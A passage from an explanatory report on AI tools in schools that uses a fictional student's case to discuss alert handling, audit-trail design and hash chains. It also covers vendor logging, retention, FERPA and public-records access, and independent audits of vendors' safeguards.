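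When reviewers cancel an alert, the cancellation should replace it on every screen, and the system should keep prompting each recipient until they confirm that they have seen it. *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, also recommends that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone and tell officers that the call began with an AI alert. The Committee represents the four students, so it is not a neutral source, but a status check at 7.17 would very likely have prevented the armed response.

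It also recommends that nobody override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree. This makes sense for someone looking at the same picture as the reviewers, but it should not apply to a principal who sees a gun through the window.

Monitoring software keeps running after the school closes, so someone has to be on duty whenever it can raise an urgent alert. Gaggle says that in severe cases it contacts people the district has named, even at night and at weekends. Those people may not answer, so a school needs a deputy for each contact and a time limit after which an unanswered alert goes to the deputy. England's product standards leave evening cover to the school. A school that can't provide it should at least tell students so and have the software show them a crisis line.

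The person who handles an alert should record what they saw, what they decided and why, even when they decide to do nothing. Because officials in Lawrence had recorded their judgements, the district could adjust its software's settings and the Associated Press could calculate the share of alerts judged to be non-issues. Baltimore County's records were less complete, and the inspector general could not confirm that staff had attended Omnilert training because nobody produced attendance logs.

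Schools can rehearse the whole procedure. For example, the district could warn the police, send a test alert one evening, cancel it two minutes later, and time how long each person takes to confirm the alert and the cancellation.

Under a working procedure, someone would open the alert soon after 7.41 pm and read Tess's message together with the ones before it. They should not start by ringing her home, because the man she is afraid of might answer. In England they could call the council's out-of-hours social workers, or the police if she seemed to be in immediate danger. If she turned out to have been quoting a story, they would have to tell everyone they had called and check that each of them had got the message.

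## What should an audit trail record, and what can it prove?

Suppose Tess's father asks the school in January what the AI tutor told her on that Tuesday evening in October, who found out, and what they did about it. By then staff may have forgotten the details, and the vendor may have replaced the model. An audit trail should let someone who wasn't there answer his questions.

Organisations often keep the technical part of an audit trail but lose the record of people's decisions. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that records of who approved what tend to be scattered across email threads, configuration files and other tools. They propose logging each human decision alongside the technical events, with the person responsible, the reason and links to supporting documents. They designed this for organisations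 that adapt and run language models. Their trial software shows that programmers can build such a log, but it doesn't show that investigators learn more from it. The idea still suits schools, because the most important facts after an alert are usually about what people did.

### The record of one evening

A complete trail for Tess's evening would have two linked records, one for her message and one for her mark. Tess and the details in this table are fictional.

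| Field | Her message | Her suggested mark | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday 6 October 2026, 19:40:12, UK time | 19:58:03 the same evening | When did it happen, and in what order? |
| Pseudonymous user | Student 4827; the school holds the list of names | Student 4827 | Whose record is it, and who can identify her? |
| Tool and model version | Tutor 5.2, model release of 14 September | Marking module 3.1, same model | Which software produced the output? |
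| System instructions and settings | Tutor instructions, version 31; distress filter on | Marking instructions, version 12; mark scheme F6 | How had the vendor and school set it up? |
| Prompt | Her full message and the conversation before it | Her worksheet answers | What did the tool receive? |
| Response | The tutor's full reply | 11 out of 20, with marks for each question | What did the tool produce? |
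| Filter result | Possible danger at home, score 0.82 | Not applicable | Did the software recognise a problem? |
| Alert sent and received | Sent 19:41:02, delivered 19:41:05, opened 19:52 | On the teacher's screen Wednesday, opened 08:10 | Did it reach a person, and when? |
| What the reviewer saw | The message, the reply and four earlier messages | The worksheet, suggested mark and mark scheme | What did the person have to go on? |
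| Decision | Called the council's out-of-hours social workers at 20:04 | Changed 11 to 12 at 08:14 | What did the person do? |
| Reason | She is scared of an adult at home, so ringing home could put her at risk | Question 9: her 1½ equals the 3/2 in the mark scheme | Why did they do it? |
| Later correction or appeal | Wednesday: lead adds a note of a conversation with Tess | None | Did anyone revise the decision? |

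The teacher's reason for changing Tess's mark can help other students too. If the platform marked 1½ wrong for her, it probably did the same to every student who wrote the answer that way, and the vendor can correct the fault for all of them. The vendor couldn't identify the fault from a record that showed only her mark changing from 11 to 12.

Timestamps also need care, because systems may log them in different time zones. In early October, 19:40 in the UK is 18:40 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which many servers use. If the platform logged the alert in UTC and the safeguarding lead's phone logged its opening in UK time, an 11-minute response would look like 71 minutes.

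If a tool looks up documents before it answers, its audit trail also needs a field for sources. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes design workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawaiʻi, who wanted to know which sources an AI answer used and whether it gave a Western or a Native Hawaiian account of events.

### What a missing field does to an inquiry

Suppose the tutor had ignored what Tess wrote in October and asked her to get back to fractions. In January an investigator types the same message into the platform and gets a kind reply that suggests talking to a trusted adult. If the audit trail doesn't record the model version, nobody can tell why the replies differ. The vendor may have replaced a faulty model in November, in which case other students probably got bad replies all autumn. Or the model may be the same, and the October reply was a rare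 failure that could happen again, since a language model can answer the same message differently each time.

If the developer still offered the model, the vendor could use the exact version and instructions to run the October set-up a few hundred times and count the bad replies. The investigator needs both the version and the instructions because even a short change to the instructions can badly alter the results, as it did in Habibullah and colleagues' marking tests.

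The filter result matters most when the filter finds nothing, because a log that stores only alerts has no record of a missed message. If the log holds a score for every message, an investigator can tell whether the filter misjudged Tess's message or wasn't running that evening. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, covers these cases by counting an expected change that does not occur as an event.

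Suppose the safeguarding lead opened the alert at 19:52 and closed it a minute later with no further action. The lead may have known that a social worker was already on the way to the house, thought Tess was quoting a story, or pressed the wrong button. Unless the log records a reason, all three would leave the same entry, and the school couldn't tell whether it needed to change anything. People can invent a better reason afterwards, so the log should also show when they wrote it.

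Designers are probably most likely to forget to record what the reviewer saw. In Baltimore County, the principal likely reported a gun because of how the alert looked on their phone, which the times of the alert and its cancellation would not have shown.

### What the draft standards cover

Two standards in preparation should help vendors meet the EU AI Act's duty to keep logs. One is ISO/IEC's international draft on AI system logging, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and the other is CEN's European companion to it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and CEN's had gone out for formal comment. They are listed for publication in May and June 2027, about six months before the Act's duties for high-risk education tools begin.

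The 2025 ISO/IEC draft suggests that a log entry can contain a time, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity level. Its examples include a "user override event", and it lets people add notes by hand. A vendor that followed the draft could therefore record that Tess's teacher changed the 11 to a 12, and why. But the draft leaves the vendor a lot of discretion. It requires links between related entries only if they help to manage risk, fit the product's purpose and are technically feasible.

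CEN's draft mainly covers how the AI system functions. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that the vendor or an authority can verify that it was working as approved. Its only section on the people who review results concerns remote biometric identification, so the draft probably does not fill the gap that the Act leaves for grading tools.

### How to make tampering detectable

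A log is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. Append-only storage allows new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones, so a safeguarding lead who gets a time wrong adds a correction and the original stays. Access rights should also be separated so that nobody administers the log of their own work. For example, the engineer who writes the AI tutor's instructions should not be able to change the record of which instructions were in use and when.

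An administrator can usually switch these protections off, and a hash chain helps to detect what happens if they do. A hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

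hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the text of entry number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so a fixed word takes the place of the earlier fingerprint. (The trial software by Ojewale and colleagues uses "GENESIS".)

Suppose Tess's evening produces five entries:

1. r₁ is her message.
2. r₂ is the tutor's reply.
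3. r₃ is the filter result, "no concern".
4. r₄ is her finished worksheet.
5. r₅ is the suggested mark.

The filter has missed her message, and someone at the vendor later changes r₃ to "alert sent". The stored h₃ no longer matches the entry. If they replace h₃ too, h₄ no longer matches, because it was calculated from the old h₃. Anyone who recalculates the chain from the beginning will find the mismatch.

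But a vendor that holds the whole log can change r₃ and then recalculate h₃, h₄ and h₅ so that every link fits again. A computer can do this very quickly, even with thousands of entries. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for records of AI-assisted work, acknowledges this weakness. So does *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety screen for AI systems that design genetic material. The screen's chain can detect accidental damage and tampering by ordinary users, but not a rewrite by an administrator. The screen can also mix a secret key into the fingerprints, which protects against someone who can edit the log but lacks the key, but not against a vendor that has both.

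The solution is to give someone else a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the platform had emailed h₅ to the school at 8 pm on Tuesday, the rewritten chain would end in a different fingerprint, and the school could prove that something had changed. To avoid detection, the vendor would need altered records that produced the same fingerprint, and no publicly known method can find these for SHA-256.

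The school should also keep the number of entries, because a valid chain is still valid after its end is cut off. Without that number, a vendor could delete the last few entries and present a shorter log that passed every check. A vendor that lodges a fingerprint only at midnight can also rewrite that evening's entries until then.

None of this requires a public blockchain. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) describes a signed internal log with occasional outside anchoring as sufficient. For a school, a daily email containing 64 characters and a number would be enough. The email should probably go to the district or another outside body, because the school's own conduct may be in question. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust an organisation that runs its own append-only log.

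The school can delete Tess's message without breaking the hash chain if the chain entry holds only a fingerprint of the message and the text is stored separately.

### What an intact log can leave out

An unbroken chain can show that nobody has changed the entries since the vendor lodged the fingerprint, but not that the entries were accurate or complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it. AuditWeave similarly assumes that the software records events faithfully.

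Logs from large vendors can have gaps. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (August 2025) reported that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could be made to use a file without naming it in the audit record. Microsoft has since fixed this. A hash chain would not have revealed the gap, because it can only show whether records were altered after they were written.

A school can check a log for gaps by sending test messages. A staff member logs in with a dummy student account, sends ten messages, notes the time of each, and then requests the records. If any message is missing, the log is incomplete. Ten messages are enough to expose a badly broken log but can miss an occasional fault, since a log that lost 5% of messages at random would pass the test 60% of the time. The tester should also try each way of reaching the tool, because a gap may affect only one of them, such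 as the phone app.

For most schools, missing entries are probably a bigger danger than a vendor forging its records. I would make this test a condition of purchase before asking for a hash chain.

### The logging clause in the AFT standard

American districts can now ask for specific contract terms on logging. The *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is an agreement between the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training initiative, and AI companies. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), signed it for the academy on 7 September 2026. Microsoft, the only company to have signed version 1.0, agreed to offer the standard's main protections to US school customers that request them.

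The section on audit logging, B4, contains four duties:

- The company must log all access to student and staff data in enough detail "to reconstruct a complete audit trail".
- It must keep the logs for at least 180 days.
- It must protect them so that "standard users" cannot modify them.
- The customer must be able to query them, through an administrative interface or on request.

Another section requires each access record to include the time, the user and what the user did. Together these terms should let the school tell Tess's father who opened her conversation, including any of the company's staff.

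The logging requirements cover decisions in much less detail. The log would show that the safeguarding lead opened the message at 19:52, but B4 does not clearly require it to show what the lead did next. Elsewhere, the standard calls for meaningful human review or prior approval of AI decisions and rules out automated grading without human review, but it does not clearly require a record of that review. It does call for complete audit logging when an AI tool can act for a user, for example by sending messages or submitting work.

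The ban on changes by "standard users" also leaves out administrators and the company's engineers. A lodged fingerprint would reveal their changes too, but the standard doesn't require one.

Deleting the text itself could cause more trouble. For its own use, the academy intends the company to delete prompts and responses at the end of each session, unless the academy has chosen a longer period for a specific educational purpose. If Tess's school had the same setting and her session ended with the worksheet at 19:58, a lead who opened the alert at 19:52 could have read her message, but one who opened it at 20:30 might have found nothing unless the alert contained a copy.

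The standard allows companies to keep data longer to protect users from harm, but doesn't require it. Under zero data retention, the standard makes the customer solely responsible for keeping any records it needs. The access log could therefore show for 180 days that someone had opened a conversation, even though the conversation itself no longer existed.

### What Google and Microsoft let schools retrieve

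School administrators can search prompts and responses from Google's Gemini chatbot by user and date, and export them. Google (2025) extended this to all its education editions in May 2025. But according to the same announcement, Google retains no prompts or responses from Gemini features inside its other programs, such as "Help me write" in Gmail. If a teacher used this feature to draft an email about Tess, the school might find the sent email but not the AI's draft, so it couldn't tell how carefully the teacher had checked the draft.

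For these features, the school has to rely on an event log. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists fields for the user, action, program, time, device and network. It doesn't list the text or the model version, though Google notes the list is not exhaustive.

Access to some tools for analysing these logs depends on which edition the school pays for. Google's *Export Gemini Audit logs to BigQuery* (2025) lists export to BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, for two education editions, Standard and Plus, but does not mention the basic one, Education Fundamentals. Google (2026) began rolling out audit logs for Gemini Notebook, which stores users' documents and chats, only on 3 September 2026.

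Microsoft's log is more detailed. For each exchange with Copilot, Microsoft lists the user, the time, the program, the files Copilot used, and the name and version of the model. The log also flags apparent attempts to get round the model's restrictions. Each message has an identifying number, but the listed fields don't include its text. Microsoft says an administrator can view the text in a separate tool if the right permissions and policies are enabled. A school that sets these up only after a complaint may therefore have the messages' identifying numbers but not their text.

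Microsoft keeps Copilot records for 180 days by default, and a customer has to set its own policy to keep them longer, according to *Control 3.1* (2026), a guide aimed at financial firms. A school that builds its own tutor with Copilot Studio can keep much less, because Microsoft lets such customers turn off the audit logs in its compliance portal and prevent message text from being kept.

| Field | Google Gemini | Microsoft Copilot | AFT standard |
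|---|---|---|---|
| User and time | Listed | Listed | Required for access to data |
| Model version | Not listed | Listed | Not specified |
| Instructions and settings | Not listed | Administrators' changes to settings; version of any custom agent | Not specified |
| Prompt and response | Available for the chatbot, but not for features such as "Help me write" | Available in a separate tool | Customer sets how long to keep them |
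| Filter result | Not listed | Attempts to get round restrictions | Not specified |
| Reviewer's decision and reason | Not listed | Not listed | Not clearly required |

The gap in the last row is the hardest for Google or Microsoft to fill. A general assistant produces a paragraph but cannot detect that a teacher later pasted half of it into a school report. The school would have to record the decision in its marking system or child protection files, with the time or message number needed to match it to the assistant's output.

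A specialist platform like Tess's can do better, because the vendor also controls the screen where the teacher confirms the mark. Before buying such a product, a school could ask the vendor for the full record of one test event and compare it with the twelve fields above.

### Finding rubber-stamping in the logs

A good log can also show how staff oversee the tool from week to week. If a teacher confirms 30 suggested marks in 40 seconds, she hasn't read 30 worksheets on that screen, although she may have marked them on paper first. A long review time proves less, because a worksheet can be open while the teacher does something else.

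Averages can obscure the cases that matter most. Suppose a safeguarding lead opens nine alerts within five minutes each, but takes 36 hours to open a tenth that arrived on a Saturday night. The median response time is still under five minutes. A school should review its slowest responses individually and measure response times for evenings and weekends separately from those for the school day.

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that people change. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imagined hospital where patients' follow-up care went wrong after doctors used AI to draft notes. Investigators need to know, among other things, how often doctors accepted the drafts with minimal edits.

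An override rate of zero is a reasonable warning sign, but only over enough cases. Suppose a tool gets 5% of marks wrong, and a careful teacher catches 90% of those errors and changes nothing else. She will change about 4.5% of the marks. She has about a 25% chance of accepting a class set of 30 without any changes, so one unchanged set is only weak evidence of careless review. Her chance of accepting 100 marks in a row is about 1%.

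A low override rate could mean that the tool is accurate or that nobody is checking. Planted errors help to tell these apart. Suppose teachers change a share o of the ordinary marks and catch a share c of the wrong marks that the school has planted. If they catch real errors equally often, then about o ÷ c of the ordinary marks were wrong to begin with, and the share they missed is:

missed = o ÷ c − o

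The table applies this to three departments that have each confirmed 1,000 ordinary marks and changed 20 of them, an override rate of 2%.

| Planted errors caught | Estimated wrong marks in 1,000 | Changed by teachers | Estimated errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| 20 of 50 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 of 50 | 200 | 20 | 180 |

Override rates alone don't distinguish the three departments. In the first, the tool is good and the teachers are checking it. In the third, one mark in five is wrong and almost all the errors reach students.

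These estimates are rough. For the second department, the uncertainty in the catch rate alone gives a range of about 16 to 56 missed errors. The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones, and that every mark the teachers changed was wrong. The second assumption is doubtful because the tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment often rejected correct advice, so someone should re-mark a sample of the changes.

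Schools should also avoid setting a target for the override rate. A teacher who knows the head wants 5% can change one mark in twenty without reading anything. A test that uses planted errors is harder to pass without reading, as long as staff can't tell which errors were planted.

### What stays outside the log

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. If Tess stopped doing her homework after a cold reply from the tutor, the log would record both events without showing that one led to the other. It also can't show whether a reviewer thought about a decision. The planted errors measure how often a group of teachers notices mistakes, but not whether Tess's teacher thought about her mark.

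The log also can't show whether a student came to harm. It can show that the safeguarding lead called social workers at 20:04, but someone has to talk to Tess to find out whether she was safe that night. It doesn't prove that she wrote the message either, because it identifies only the account, and a sibling could have been using her laptop.

Much of what students tell AI never enters a school's records, because they often confide in it on their own devices and accounts. Teachers can also work outside the school's systems, for example by pasting a worksheet into a chatbot on a personal account. Microsoft sells logging that covers some outside AI products when people use them through a browser or network the school manages, but it wouldn't cover a teacher's own laptop at home.

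## Who should see the records, and how long should they be kept?

A full record of Tess's evening would help her father find out what happened. It would also show that Tess, who is 13, said she was afraid of someone at home, and a hacker could read that as easily as her father could.

The best argument for keeping these records is that a student rarely has other evidence. If the tutor dismissed Tess's message and the platform then deleted the conversation, it would be her word against the vendor's assurance that its tutor handles these messages well. Deletion would protect her privacy, but it would also protect the vendor and the school from blame. And if the tutor gave other students the same bad reply, nobody could identify those students.

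The best argument for deleting the records is that they are numerous and intimate, and hardly any will ever be needed. Securly, a company that sells web filtering to schools, analysed nearly 1.2 million exchanges between students and AI in less than three months. Langreo reports that Securly classed about one in 50 as a possible sign of violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. Clarke (2026) notes that AI learning platforms also log how long a student hesitates before answering and how fast they work. Over several years, such records could become a detailed account of how a child thought and struggled. A leak of that account couldn't be undone, and people the school didn't choose might demand to see it.

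### What zero data retention leaves behind

Under the AFT standard, zero data retention covers only the text of prompts and responses. The company must still keep its access logs, and it may keep technical data that nobody can link to a student or teacher.

"Zero data retention" can also apply to only one of the companies involved in a product. The developer of the model behind Tess's tutor might delete everything when she logs off, while the vendor of the maths platform keeps every word for years. A school told that a product has zero data retention should ask whose storage that covers.

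Zero data retention leaves record-keeping to the customer, so the form that the National Academy for AI Instruction would sign includes a box confirming that it has set up its own secure logging system "where required". Without such a system, a school will have nothing to show Tess's father. Setting one up means that there is still a file on each student, which the school now has to protect, perhaps with a single technician.

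By default, the academy deletes data at the end of each session. That suits an organisation that trains teachers, but much less so a children's tutor. The academy can keep data longer for a specific educational purpose, but finding out how the tutor answered a frightened student doesn't clearly count as one.

Schools increasingly have to decide for themselves how long data is kept. In November 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement, aligned with the AFT standard, that lets schools control how long the company keeps data and when it deletes it (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*). The terms also apply to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts.

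Deletion may take months. The AFT standard gives a company up to 180 days after a school's request to remove data from its active systems, and allows purge cycles of up to 180 days for backups. A school that promises families it deletes chats after 30 days should check whether the chats are erased by then or only scheduled for deletion.

### What is left of Tess's evening after a month

Suppose Tess's father asks on Friday 6 November, 31 days after she wrote her message. The table applies if the platform deletes text on schedule, the access log lasts 180 days and the school keeps its child protection notes separately.

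| What he wants to know | Session only | 30 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Tess use the tutor that evening? | Yes, according to the access log | Yes, according to the access log | Yes, according to the access log |
| What did she and the tutor write, if the filter raised an alert? | Only what the alert or the safeguarding lead's notes copied | The same, unless someone saved the conversation in time | The whole conversation |
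| What did they write, if the filter missed her message? | Only what Tess remembers | Only what Tess remembers | The whole conversation |
| What did the safeguarding lead do, and why? | Whatever the lead wrote down | Whatever the lead wrote down | Whatever the lead wrote down |
| Was 11 out of 20 fair? | Unclear, unless the school stores worksheets elsewhere | Unclear, unless the school stores worksheets elsewhere | Her answers and the marks for each question |

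Under the 30-day setting, his request comes a day too late. A request in October would have been in time, so a short retention period is much more useful when families know that they can ask and how soon they need to.

FERPA also forbids a school from destroying records that a parent has asked to inspect, but it gives the school up to 45 days to answer. If a tool is set to delete conversations automatically after 30 days, it could delete the one requested before the school responds. The AFT standard allows exceptions for documented legal holds, but a staff member has to remember to place one.

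Under the 180-day setting, the record of the conversation would last until 4 April, long enough for an inquiry in January but probably not for a lawsuit. Student journalists in Lawrence, Kansas, told Schneider that they waited months for meaningful answers to their records requests. A delay like that could use up most of the 180 days.

Longer storage also means a breach exposes more records. If 1,000 students each send eight messages a week, a school that keeps messages for 30 days holds about 34,000 student messages at any time during term, and one that keeps them for 180 days holds up to 206,000.

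### Who needs to read what

Few readers need the whole file.

| Reader | What they need | What they can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Marks, common mistakes and signs that a student is stuck | Private remarks |
| Safeguarding lead | The worrying message, the conversation around it and earlier alerts | Ordinary maths conversations |
| Parent | What the tool told their child and what the school did | Other students' names and messages |
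| Student | Their own conversations, and who has read them | Other students' records |
| Vendor | Faulty replies and the settings that produced them | The student's name |
| Auditor | A sample of cases, including staff decisions | Names, and most of the cases |
| Police | Messages about a specific danger or offence | The rest of the student's history |
| Press | Contracts, policies, and counts of alerts and false alarms | Anything a student wrote in private |

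Students also belong on this list, though they are easy to forget. FERPA gives its rights to parents until the student turns 18, although Venzke told Congress that schools may grant students rights of their own. Some states go further, such as Nebraska, where a law quoted by the Nebraska Attorney General's Office (2025) gives any public school student access to the school's records about them. In the UK, the right to see personal data belongs to the child, though a parent can often use it on the child's behalf. The AFT standard lets users see and erase what an AI tool remembers about them between sessions, though younger students must do this through a parent.

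Vendors often see more than they need. Privacy International's *Whistleblower exposes security and privacy issues with school chatbot* reports that a former engineer at the company behind the Los Angeles district's chatbot said the chatbot put students' personal information into every prompt, even when it was irrelevant. But strict limits on vendors can leave the public knowing less about how students use AI. The AFT standard, for example, forbids companies from using students' data for research, which would probably rule out an analysis like Securly's.

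People outside the school can sometimes obtain student records even if the school had not planned to share them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* explains that the law lets schools disclose records to appropriate people in an emergency, and sometimes to the juvenile justice system. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, reported that immigration authorities, the Department of Education and congressional committees had all sought student records in the Trump administration's first 100 days. A student who gets an AI tutor's help with an essay about her family's move to America may reveal her parents' immigration status. The school can insist on a valid legal order before handing over the conversation, but it generally has to comply with one if it still has the conversation.

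### When parents may inspect an AI chat

FERPA lets parents inspect "education records", which are records that are directly related to a student and maintained by the school or someone acting for it. Tess's conversation is clearly related to her. It is harder to say whether the school maintains it, because FERPA's regulations predate the widespread use of technology in schools, as the NEA (2025), a teachers' union, points out.

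In 2002 the Supreme Court suggested that a maintained record is one kept in something like a filing cabinet or a permanent secure database. A federal court in California later held that emails about a student counted as maintained only if the district had put them in the student's file. On that reasoning, a chat log that disappears after 30 days might not count. The U.S. Department of Education takes a broader view. It wrote in a letter to schools that, with certain exceptions, all information directly related to a student is part of the student's education records.

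A school that stores a student's chats under her name should expect to have to show them to her parents. There may be nothing to show under zero data retention, because FERPA applies only to information from tangible records, according to AACRAO's *Ask the FERPA Professors* (2024), an advice column for college registrars. FERPA also doesn't cover a conversation on a student's private account unless the school obtains a copy.

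Staff chats with AI tools about a student may or may not be education records. The University of Wisconsin–Madison tells its staff that an AI summary of a meeting may be an education record or a "sole possession record", depending on how they use it. A sole possession record is a personal memory aid that its author shares with nobody except a temporary substitute, and parents have no right to see it. If Tess's teacher asked a chatbot to summarise her own notes on Tess and then emailed the summary to a colleague, the summary would no longer be a sole possession record.

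Parents can still see sensitive material that a school keeps in a separate file. In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Education (2026) found that California's policies had led schools to treat plans for supporting transgender students as "unofficial records" and withhold them. The California Department of Education's *Further Update Regarding FERPA* (2026) then confirmed that parents may see these plans even when they are stored outside a student's main file, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *School districts on notice* (2026).

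How much further parents' rights go is disputed. LA School Report found that most student privacy experts think the U.S. Department of Education misinterprets FERPA. The law gives parents a right to inspect records but does not generally require schools to volunteer them. Courts have since relied on the Constitution rather than FERPA. In a July statement, the department (2026) cited two 2026 rulings, one by the Supreme Court, that California's rules on withholding information about students' gender identity probably violate parents' rights.

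Parents have a strong claim to know what the records show, because they are responsible for the child all year and may be best placed to help. In *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), a school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, says that families often don't know their child is struggling until the school contacts them.

Giving parents an automatic right to see records could endanger Tess, because her mother could ask for the conversation and show it to her boyfriend. FERPA normally gives each parent full access unless a court order or similar document removes it. It has no general exception for records that could put a student in danger at home, though state child protection laws may keep an abuse report confidential. UK law suits this case better because it lets a school refuse a parent's request for information about possible abuse if disclosure would not be in the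 child's best interests.

### Public records requests in Washington State

Washington's Public Records Act covers almost any writing about government business that a public agency prepares, owns, uses or retains. JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide* cites a 2015 ruling that even automatic logs of internet use were public records, and argues that an employee's AI prompts can be too. Reporters have obtained thousands of pages of city officials' ChatGPT conversations, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025).

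Those conversations showed how much people had changed the AI's drafts. In one letter from a mayor's office supporting a grant application, about half the sentences fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output. A parent or reporter could make the same comparison to check how carefully a head teacher had reviewed an AI-written discipline policy. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public is entitled to the prompts as well as the results, because the prompts help determine what the AI writes. This seems right for the prompts staff use to write policy, but much less so for those a 13-year-old uses for homework.

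Washington's Public Records Act exempts personal information in student files, so a district should normally withhold or redact students' chats. This protection failed in Vancouver when reporters asked what kinds of content set off alerts from Gaggle, the district's monitoring software. Officials replied with links to Gaggle's saved screenshots, not realising that anyone with a link could open them.

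As a result, the reporters received almost 3,500 sensitive documents with students' names on them. Students had written about suicide, eating disorders, addiction and heartbreak, and some documents contained role-play with AI chatbots. At least six students had potentially been outed to school officials. The district apologised. The documents were exposed without any hacking, and a criminal with the same links could have used the names for blackmail.

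The press can learn a lot without reading these records. The Associated Press used the district's own counts to establish how many of Lawrence's alerts were false, and the student journalists there asked for contracts and internal messages. Districts could publish counts like Lawrence's every year, which would give reporters less reason to request the underlying files.

### What students know about being recorded

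England's product standards call for products to repeat a privacy notice at regular intervals, in language suited to the student's age. They also refer vendors to a data protection code under which children should be clearly told if someone is monitoring them. A notice that only a parent signs at the start of the school year would not meet these expectations.

In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised students confidentiality for an assignment about mental health, without knowing that the school was trying out Gaggle. The software then alerted officials to something private that a student had disclosed. An advocate told the school board that an alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. In 2023, the board voted to stop using Gaggle.

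Students who know they are being monitored may ask fewer questions. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she told Bryan and Lurye. The Vancouver counsellor said students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them.

Telling students about monitoring software can also help them. A student near Seattle who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to communicate with school staff, knowing that an adult would read the messages.

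These accounts don't show which reaction is more common. Saha and colleagues cite research suggesting that restrictive ways of protecting children online undermine their autonomy and trust, though much of that research concerns parental controls. Bryan and Lurye also mention a 2023 report in which RAND researchers found little evidence that AI monitoring either helps or harms students.

Gaggle's chief executive argues that a school computer is the wrong place for free self-exploration, since the school could be liable if a student used it to make a threat. A school can reasonably take this position if it tells students so, but some students have no other computer. For a tutor like Tess's, the school could display a short message explaining that it stores conversations for 30 days, that an adult may read them if the software flags a possible danger to someone, and whom to contact for a private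 talk. The school should not promise Tess that her parents will never see what she writes, because it may be unable to keep that promise.

### Storing and showing less

Schools and vendors can reduce the conflict by storing the text of conversations separately from the facts about them, such as times, account numbers and model versions. They can then let only a few people read the text and delete it after a few weeks, while keeping the rest longer. After the deletion, an investigator can see that Tess and the tutor exchanged messages at 19:40, but not what they wrote. The remaining data can also reveal sensitive information. An entry that reads "possible danger at home, score 0.82" reveals most of her secret, so filter results need the same protection as the text.

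Another option is to keep flagged messages longer than ordinary ones. Suppose the school with 1,000 students keeps ordinary messages for 30 days and flagged ones for 180, and the filter flags one message in 50. It would hold about 38,000 student messages at a time, compared with 206,000 if it kept them all for 180 days. For a student-facing tutor, this is probably better than using one period for all messages, provided the school has checked how soon families usually complain. If many complaints arrive after six weeks, 30 days is too short for the ordinary messages.

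If flagged conversations are kept longer than others, students whose risky messages the filter missed are at a disadvantage, because their conversations are deleted first. Even a good filter may miss a third of risky messages. Students whom the filter wrongly flagged would have their conversations kept for the longer period, unless the school went back to the shorter period once a reviewer decided the alert was false.

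Logging every time someone opens a conversation can discourage staff from reading out of curiosity, and it lets a student find out who has read her conversations. But it can't undo a privacy violation, and somebody has to check the log. It also requires readers to identify themselves, which may slow an urgent response. After the Vancouver leak, Gaggle began requiring a login to view a screenshot once 72 hours have passed. Until then, anyone with the link can open it, because emergency contacts often view alerts late at night on their phones. During that time, an access log might show that someone opened the screenshot but not who.

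Teachers can also receive reports without the text of a conversation, as England's product standards recommend. The Department for Education also expects products to store only what monitoring and safeguarding require, and to let only authorised staff see it. The report on Tess might say that she had shared something personal about her family. That would keep her exact words from her form teacher, but the same report could describe a student who had mentioned a grandmother's birthday. Someone trained in child protection therefore needs to be able to open the conversation before the platform deletes it.

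## Do vendors' stated safeguards hold up when someone tests them?

A vendor may promise that its tutor will detect a message like Tess's, alert the school and not share her conversation with advertisers. Schools rarely test such promises, but auditors, academics, regulators and campaigners have tested some since 2024. They found that some safeguards worked but many existed only in the vendor's documents.

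### What vendors could show an auditor

Between September and December 2025, the EDDS Institute, which audits educational technology, examined ten platforms widely used in the UK. It sent its findings to the House of Commons Education Committee's inquiry into AI in education. The auditors read each vendor's documents, inspected the software, worked through it on screen and assessed the company's organisation. They then compared the claims in the documents with what the software did.

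Suppose a vendor promises in its policy that only a few named staff can read students' messages. A reviewer who reads only the policy will record that the safeguard exists, but an auditor might test it by logging in with an account that should have no access and trying to open a message.

In several cases, vendors could not produce a completed Data Protection Impact Assessment, evidence of security testing or proof of safeguarding controls. Some could not say clearly who was responsible for students' data. Governance of AI features was often underdeveloped, and some platforms had none. The EDDS Institute warns that a system that looks compliant on paper may not have working safeguards, and that proper governance may be missing even when a system is technically robust. A school that chooses by paperwork could therefore reject the safer product.

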